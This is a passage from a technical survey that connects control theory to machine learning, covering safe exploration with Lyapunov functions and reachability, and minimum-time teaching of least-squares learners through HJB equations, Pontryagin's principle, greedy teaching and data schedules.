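Suppose the term x³ in the cubic example is unknown. Its slope is at most 12 on |x| ≤ 2. With M = 2, K = K′ = 12, δ = 0.005 and e = 0.01, the margin is 0.26. With k = 4.3, V falls that fast only when |x| is above about 0.25, so the proof guarantees convergence to within about 0.25 of the target but no closer. Data alone cannot determine K, because the plant could behave differently between the data points.

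*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) describes how Zhou and colleagues used such bounds to transfer a stability guarantee from a learned model to the true plant. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses dReal to verify a controller, learned from data, for a three-state plant in which a magnet holds an iron ball at a chosen height.

### Exploring safely on a live machine

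A learner that collects its data on a real machine must keep the machine safe before it has a good model. In 2002, Perkins and Barto proposed restricting a reinforcement learner to actions that lower a known Lyapunov function V by at least Δ until the machine reaches the goal. Whichever of these actions the learner chooses, the machine then reaches the goal within V(x₀)/Δ steps, rounded up. If V starts at 10 and Δ is 0.5, even a learner that chooses among them at random gets there within 20 steps. The designer must know V and be certain which actions lower it, but does not need a complete model.

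Berkenkamp and colleagues weakened that assumption in 2017. They assume an approximate model with an unknown error, known limits on how fast the dynamics can change, and an initial controller that is safe near the target. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction an uncertainty, estimates the error. A state counts as certified only if

predicted next V + allowance for uncertainty + allowance for grid spacing < current V

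If the current V is 1 and the other terms are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.05, the state passes because they sum to 0.95, which is less than V. If the uncertainty allowance rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the sum is 1.05 and the state fails. The learner explores where it is most uncertain, but only inside the certified sublevel set. New data reduce the uncertainty and can enlarge that set. The guarantee holds with high probability if the statistical assumptions are correct. The grid limits the method to plants with few state variables, and V has to be given in advance. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause later trained a neural network to represent V.

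The 2018 method of Chow and colleagues does not need a model of the dynamics, but it does need a baseline policy that already meets the safety limit. Its Lyapunov function L bounds the expected future safety cost instead of measuring the distance to a target. If d(x) is the immediate cost, every new policy must satisfy

d(x) + expected next L ≤ L(x)

Adding this inequality over an episode shows that the expected total cost is at most the value of L at the start. Suppose the limit is 0.1 collisions per episode and the baseline causes 0.06. Spreading the remaining 0.04 over 100 steps allows an extra 0.0004 collisions per step. The proof requires exact values of L, but large problems need a neural approximation. A limit on expected cost also permits some accidents, as in the constrained reinforcement learning of Mestres and colleagues.

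Fisac and colleagues instead add a safety layer, based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, that works with any learning algorithm. They assume known dynamics plus an unknown disturbance that stays within estimated bounds. For each state, they compute the safety margin that the best controller can guarantee against the worst disturbance. The learner may act freely while this margin is positive, and the safe controller takes over when it reaches zero.

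Suppose a vehicle approaches a wall at 4 metres per second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and a disturbance is assumed to reduce this by at most 1. The worst-case stopping distance is 4²/(2 × 4) = 2 metres, so the safety layer must start braking at least 2 metres from the wall. If it brakes at 2 metres and the disturbance reaches 3, the vehicle needs 4 metres to stop and hits the wall. Fisac and colleagues use a Gaussian process to estimate the disturbance, and make the safety layer intervene earlier when new measurements contradict the estimate. They demonstrated the method on a quadrotor that learned to control its height while a fan disturbed it.

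The margin proves safety but not convergence, because a parked vehicle is safe but never reaches its target. Computing the margin on a grid becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. With 50 points per variable, six variables require about 16 billion grid points. In 2021, Bansal and Tomlin replaced the grid with a neural network, which can handle more variables but makes approximation errors, so the learned margin also needs verification.

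## The minimum time to reach a target parameter

A settling-time bound applies to one algorithm, whereas the minimum time accounts for every admissible choice of inputs. Lessard and colleagues computed the minimum time for the least-squares learner whose teacher knows the starting parameters w₀, the target w* and the update rule.

In the examples below, the inputs satisfy ‖x‖ ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1. For small step sizes the learner follows

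dw/dt = (y − w·x)x

and one unit of time corresponds to about 1/η training examples.

### The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation

Let T(w) be the minimum time from w to w*. After a short time h under the best input, the remaining time is T(w) − h, and no other input leaves less. In the limit this becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation:

min over x and y of ∇T(w)·(y − w·x)x = −1, with T(w*) = 0

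With one parameter and the target 1, we can solve it by hand:

T(w) = 1.5 + ln(2(1 − w)) for w ≤ ½

T(w) = 2(1 − w²) for ½ ≤ w ≤ 1

T(w) = ln((1 + w)/2) for w ≥ 1

When w is below ½, the best example is (1, 1). Between ½ and 1 it is (1/(2w), 1), because a larger input would bring the learner's prediction too close to the largest allowed label and leave little error to learn from. Above 1 it is (1, −1). The minimum time to go from 0 to the target of 1 is 2.19, which agrees with the 22 steps the best teacher needs at η = 0.1. The parameter grows much more slowly than it shrinks, taking 6 units of time to go from 1 to 2 but only 0.41 to return.

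T is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it falls at unit rate under the best input, so it is a CLF wherever it is smooth. But in the one-parameter example, its slope jumps from −4 to ½ at the target. In several dimensions, it can have kinks at starting points where two routes take equally long. Lessard and colleagues point to viscosity solutions, a generalised kind of solution that allows such kinks.

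Other researchers use the connection to find CLFs. Camilli, Grüne and Wirth (2008), in *Control Lyapunov Functions and Zubov's Method*, construct them by solving optimal control problems. *Synthesis of control Lyapunov functions and stabilizing feedback strategies* (2019) solves such a problem only up to the edge of a small region around the target and uses a known local function inside that region.

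### Pontryagin's principle

The HJB equation has to be solved at every state. Pontryagin's maximum principle applies along a single path. It introduces a vector p(t), the co-state, which equals ∇T along an optimal path where T is smooth. For the least-squares learner, an optimal path must satisfy three conditions:

dp/dt = (p·x)x

x and y minimise (y − w·x)(p·x)

(y − w·x)(p·x) = −1

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Lessard and colleagues looked for paths from (−2, 1) to (1, 0) by the shooting method, which guesses p(0), integrates the equations forward and adjusts the guess until the path hits the target. They found two paths that satisfy all the conditions, one taking 2.58 units of time and the other 3.26.

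The conditions also imply that the best label is always 1 or −1, because the quantity to minimise is linear in y. If w and p are not parallel, the best x has the maximum allowed length and lies in the plane that contains w and p, because a component outside the plane would use up some of that length without lowering the quantity. Both w and p then stay in that plane.

If w and p are parallel, the best input may not be unique. Once a learner moving away from the origin has ‖w‖ > ½, any x with w·x = ½ can be optimal, and ‖w‖² grows at a rate of exactly ½. For example, a learner starting at (0.5, 0) takes exactly 1.5 units of time to reach any target of length 1 within about 39 degrees of its initial direction.

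Lessard and colleagues prove that some optimal path always lies in a plane containing w₀ and w*, so the search can be restricted to two dimensions even when the model has a million parameters. The theorem assumes the teacher can use inputs in every direction equally well, so it does not apply to a teacher who must choose from a fixed set of photographs.

### Two solvers

Since there is generally no formula for the best path, Lessard and colleagues find it numerically. Their first method, NLP (for nonlinear program), fixes the number of examples and uses an optimisation package to search for a sequence that ends at w*. A binary search then looks for the smallest number of examples for which such a sequence exists. This search is valid because the example x = 0 leaves the parameter unchanged, so a teacher can add it to any sequence that reaches w* and still end there. The second method, CNLP,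 solves the continuous problem on 100 mesh points. The target w* is (1, 0) in every case.

| Start | NLP, η = 0.4 | NLP, η = 0.02 | NLP, η = 0.001 | CNLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 3 steps | 75 steps | 1,499 steps, found in 59 s | 1.52 units, found in 4.1 s |
| (0, 2.5) | 5 steps | 76 steps | 1,519 steps, found in 53 s | 1.53 units, found in 2.4 s |
| (−1.5, 0.5) | 6 steps | 128 steps | 2,570 steps, found in 310 s | 2.59 units, found in 2.1 s |

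NLP slows down as η shrinks because it has more examples to choose, but CNLP does not. When η is small, dividing by η the time that CNLP finds to reach the target predicts the number of steps well. However, CNLP's continuous input is hard to turn into a list of examples.

Both methods solve nonconvex problems and may miss a shorter lesson, so their numerical solutions establish only upper bounds on the minimum time. The step counts also vary a little within the paper. For the first start at η = 0.001, a figure gives 1,515 steps instead of 1,499.

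### Bounds from above and below

We can bound the minimum time without solving the HJB equation by replacing its equality with an inequality. F denotes the learner's velocity, and W and φ are functions that are zero at the target.

If at every w some input makes ∇W·F ≤ −1, then T(w₀) ≤ W(w₀).

If at every w every input leaves ∇φ·F ≥ −1, then T(w₀) ≥ φ(w₀).

W is a CLF with a known rate of decrease. The condition on φ amounts to a barrier certificate, because φ(w₀) − φ(w) − t starts at zero and cannot increase.

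Lai and Motta (2018), in *Stabilizability in optimal control*, prove the upper bound for general running costs and for functions W with kinks. Suppose a cost l accumulates along the path, and there is always an input that makes ∇W·F + p₀l negative by a margin that depends on W. Then a feedback policy exists whose total cost is at most W(w₀)/p₀. If l = 1, the total cost is the arrival time.

*Construction of the Minimum Time Function for Linear Systems* (2018) explains that the states from which a system can reach the target within time t form a sublevel set of the minimum-time function. Reachable sets also give lower bounds on the minimum time. If an over-approximation of the set reachable from w₀ excludes w* at all times up to τ, the minimum time is at least τ.

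Consider the task of going from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The learner's speed is at most 1 + ‖w‖, and for any data

d‖w‖²/dt = 2(y − w·x)(w·x) ≤ ½

so ‖w‖ is at most √(1 + t/2). By time t the learner has therefore moved no further than

t + (4/3)((1 + t/2)^(3/2) − 1)

The distance to the target is √2, which this expression reaches at t = 0.68. No teacher can be faster.

This bound is loose because it allows top speed in every direction. A better one uses the length r of w and the angle θ between w and the target. If y ≥ w·x, then θ − r falls at a rate of at most

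(y − w·x)(b + w·x)/r

where b is the length of the part of x perpendicular to w. The two factors in brackets add up to at most 2, so their product is at most 1. The case y < w·x gives the same limit, 1/r. Since r is 1 at both ends, θ − r has to fall by π/2 in total. The length r also cannot be too small along the way, because r² grows at a rate of at most ½ and must be back at 1 on arrival. Combining these facts gives a minimum time of at least π/2 − π²/32, or 1.26.

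Using the distance D = ‖w − w*‖ as the CLF gives upper bounds on the minimum time T. From any state w, an input that points from w to the target w*, with the best length and label, reduces D at a rate of at least ¼. Therefore T ≤ 4D, which is 5.7 from (0, 1). On the straight line from (0, 1) to w*, the rate is at least 0.354, which tightens the bound to 4.0. Using the actual rate at each point of the line tightens it to 1.73.

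A teacher can do better by always choosing x perpendicular to w. The learner then predicts 0 for an example whose label is 1, so w moves along the unit circle at speed 1 and reaches the target at time π/2 ≈ 1.57, sooner than it would along the straight line, even though the arc is longer.

| Argument | Minimum time from (0, 1) to (1, 0) |
|---|---|
| Speed limit | at least 0.68 |
| Angle and length | at least 1.26 |
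| CNLP | 1.52 |
| Quarter circle | at most 1.57 |
| Straight line, actual speed | at most 1.73 |
| Straight line, slowest rate | at most 4.0 |
| CLF, slowest rate anywhere | at most 5.7 |

Certificates for a particular teacher, such as those for the student modelled as a POMDP, also give upper bounds on the minimum time. An unreachable target, such as (2, 1) for the two-weight network that starts at (1, 1), has no finite upper bound.

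### Greedy teaching

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, proposed a teacher that always picks the example that brings the learner closest to the target in one step. If g is the gradient of the loss on that example, the squared distance after the step is

‖w − w*‖² + η²‖g‖² − 2ηg·(w − w*)

Liu and colleagues call ‖g‖² the difficulty of the example and g·(w − w*) its usefulness. In control terms, the greedy teacher uses ‖w − w*‖² as a CLF and always chooses the example that decreases it fastest. For small steps, the bound T ≤ 4D therefore also applies to the greedy teacher's arrival time.

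They prove that greedy teaching is never slower than random teaching if, of any two learners, the one that starts closer to the target is still at least as close after each takes its best single step. The same argument applies to any teacher, so greedy teaching is optimal under this condition. For the squared loss, the condition holds if all labels are correct (y = w*·x), because the best step then shrinks the distance by the same factor from every state.

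The condition fails when the teacher can choose any label between −1 and 1. For example, with η = 0.1 and the target (1, 0), a learner at (0.51, 0) starts slightly closer to the target than one at (1.5, 0), but after the best single step for each, the first is about 0.44 away and the second about 0.25.

Lessard and colleagues compared this teacher, which they call GREEDY, with NLP and with STRAIGHT, which moves the learner along the line to the target. These are the numbers of steps to (1, 0) with η = 0.01:

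| Start | Distance | NLP | STRAIGHT | GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1.41 | 151 | 172 | 219 |
| (0, 2.5) | 2.69 | 153 | 166 | 241 |
| (−1.5, 0.5) | 2.55 | 259 | 305 | 310 |

Distance to the target does not predict the minimum time well. The second start is almost twice as far away as the first, but its shortest lesson is only two steps longer. At (1, 0) the learner can move inwards at speed 2 and sideways at up to 1.3, but outwards at no more than 0.25. GREEDY makes quick progress at first but brings the learner to the horizontal axis too close to the origin, so the learner then has to move outwards. The optimal path approaches the target from a better direction.

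The gap can be much larger. Lessard and colleagues report these step counts, again with η = 0.01:

| Start and target as printed | NLP | STRAIGHT | GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) to (2, 0) | 148 | 161 | 233 |
| (0, 2) to (4, 0) | 221 | 330 | 721 |
| (0, 4) to (8, 0) | 292 | 867 | 2,667 |
| (0, 8) to (16, 0) | 346 | 2,849 | 10,581 |

The starts and targets seem to have been swapped in both the preprint and the published conference version. One step can raise ‖w‖² by at most η/(2 − η). Going from (0, 1) to (2, 0) raises it by 3, which takes at least 597 steps, so a 148-step lesson is impossible. In the opposite direction, from (2a, 0) to (0, a), the formula for STRAIGHT gives about 162, 331, 869 and 2,852 steps, which almost exactly match the printed numbers.

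Optimal teaching does have an advantage on these reversed tasks. A teacher can keep x at a fixed angle to w, which makes the learner spiral inwards. This strategy takes about 155, 227, 295 and 348 steps on the four tasks, within 5 per cent of NLP. It never takes more than about 425 steps, however large a is, whereas the step counts for STRAIGHT and GREEDY roughly quadruple each time a doubles. The growth of the gap is therefore closer to quadratic in a, although Lessard and colleagues call it exponential.

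### Following a plan or reacting to the state

NLP and CNLP produce an open-loop plan, a list of inputs computed in advance. Lessard and colleagues warn that small numerical errors build up when a teacher follows such a plan. For the least-squares learner with η ≤ 2, the difference between two copies that receive the same examples never grows. Small errors can therefore add up, but later steps do not amplify them.

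A wrong model is more serious. Suppose the teacher plans the route from 0 to 1 in one dimension, but the true learning rate is 10 per cent lower than the teacher assumed. The plan ends after 2.19 units of time with the learner at about 0.94. A feedback policy that picks the best example for the current w reaches 1 after 2.44 units, even though the teacher does not know that the assumed rate is wrong.

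Solving the HJB equation would give such a policy, but doing so on a grid usually takes a lot of computation. *Adaptive Grid Refinement for Optimal Feedback Control* (2026) trains an agent to refine the grid where finer resolution matters. Its test problem is to cross from (−2.5, 0) to (3, 0) in a plane where the speed limit increases at heights above 1. The straight route takes 5.5 units of time, but going up to height 5, across and down again takes less than 5. Training the agent for this two-dimensional problem took 200,000 episodes.

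For the least-squares learner, the minimum time depends only on the component of w along w* and the distance of w from that axis, so a two-dimensional grid would give a feedback policy for any number of parameters. Another approach, suggested by Lessard and colleagues, is to compute the path with CNLP and use a tracking controller to keep the learner close to it.

Ancona and Bressan (2005), in *Nearly Time Optimal Stabilizing Patchy Feedbacks*, note that optimal feedback is usually discontinuous and that small perturbations can greatly change its behaviour. They accept a slightly slower feedback in return for robustness. Their feedback divides the state space into patches and holds the input constant in each one. For any ε > 0, it can bring the system within ε of the target in at most ε more than the minimum time.

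Ancona and Bressan achieve this by building the patches from an approximate minimum-time function. Joining near-optimal plans would not work, because each switch between plans could lose up to ε, and the number of plans may grow without limit as ε shrinks. Ancona and Bressan's assumptions hold for the continuous least-squares learner.

For some linear systems, the feedback needs only extreme inputs. *Time-optimal neural feedback control of nilpotent systems as a binary classification problem* (2025) trains a neural network to output either −1 or 1 at each state. The least-squares teacher's labels also take only extreme values, but the direction of x still has to vary continuously.

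### One point or a set of minimisers

The teacher wants one particular point, but a convergence proof may cover a whole set of minimisers, such as the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 for the loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)². From the origin, the minimum time to reach the line is 1.19, at (0.5, 0.5). Reaching (1, 0) takes at least 2.19 and reaching (3, −2) at least 26.2, although all three points have zero loss. A bound on the time to reach zero loss therefore gives no upper bound on the time to reach a chosen minimiser. A lower bound on that time still applies, because the learner cannot reach a point on the line before reaching the line.

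In many results, the learner succeeds once it is within a distance ε of the target. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) uses this criterion for a teacher who cannot see the learner's parameters and has to query the learner. A learner is exponentially teachable if the total number of examples and queries grows only as a power of log(1/ε).

For the least-squares learner with the target (1, 0), reaching the target exactly takes little longer than getting close to it. Since T ≤ 4D, covering the last distance ε takes at most 4ε more time. This requires that the learner can move from the target in every direction at some minimum speed, here ¼. *On the structure of the value function of optimal exit time problems* uses a general version of this requirement, called Petrov's condition, to ensure that the minimum time does not change abruptly between nearby starting points. If the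 teacher has to give correct labels, the learner's speed falls to zero at the target, so the learner never reaches it exactly.

A single-point target also causes numerical difficulties. According to *Construction of the Minimum Time Function Via Reachable Sets* (2015), the standard HJB approach requires a target set with an interior. The paper's method handles single points by computing reachable sets, but only for linear systems.

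### Optimal control of larger training runs

Researchers who apply optimal control to neural networks usually fix the length of training and minimise the error. In *Learning to Read through Machine Teaching*, Sen, Borkenhagen and colleagues (2020) chose a sequence of 10,000 training words for a network with 100 hidden units that learns to pronounce English. Choosing each word separately would be too hard, so they optimised the probabilities of the words at the start and end of training and shifted gradually between the two. The network pronounced unseen words more accurately when trained on this sequence than on random sequences or sequences based on word frequency.

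Mignacco and Mori used Pontryagin's principle to find the best order of easy and hard examples for training a simple classifier. With a constant learning rate, the best order was easy, hard, then easy again, which was also best in a test on an image classifier. When they optimised the learning rate as well, going from easy to hard was best in every setting they considered. They note that schedules that reduce the error most at each step often improve on constant ones but need not give the lowest final error, a weakness GREEDY shares.

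At the scale of language models, the method needs many shortcuts. Gu and colleagues run training forwards, then compute a co-state backwards from the end. An example scores highly if its gradients align with the co-state over the whole run. Applying the condition exactly would put all the weight on a single example, so they adjust the weights only slightly. They run this procedure on a small stand-in model and train another model to predict the scores for the full set of texts. As in the least-squares problem, the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so meeting them does not guarantee the best selection.

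*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) derives when to use one type of data during a run of fixed length. In its model, the value of adding this data at a given moment is the learning rate multiplied by a factor that never decreases over time, so adding it later is better unless the learning rate has dropped too far. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes related work that treats the step size as a control input. *On characterizing optimal learning trajectories in a class of learning problems* (2025) adds a small control to gradient flow and evaluates the parameters at a fixed time.

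A fixed-time solver can also find a minimum time. If E(t) is the lowest error that a run of length t can achieve, the minimum time to reach error ε is the smallest t with E(t) ≤ ε. The solver can search over t, just as NLP searches over the number of examples. But the target is then the set of all parameter vectors with error at most ε, not one chosen vector.

*Training for the Model You Return* (2026) comes closer to steering towards a single point. It considers a simplified problem in which the controller knows the true minimiser w*, and derives the best feedback for a run of fixed length:

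u(t) = (1/λ) ( M(t)(w* − w(t)) + N(t) ∫ (w* − w(s)) ds )

The integral runs from the start of training to time t, λ sets the penalty on control, and M and N are matrices computed backwards from the end of the run. The control depends on both the current error and the error accumulated so far, because the aim is to bring the parameters' average over the run close to w*. Both matrices are zero at the end of the run, so the control falls to zero there, and the final parameters need not equal w*.
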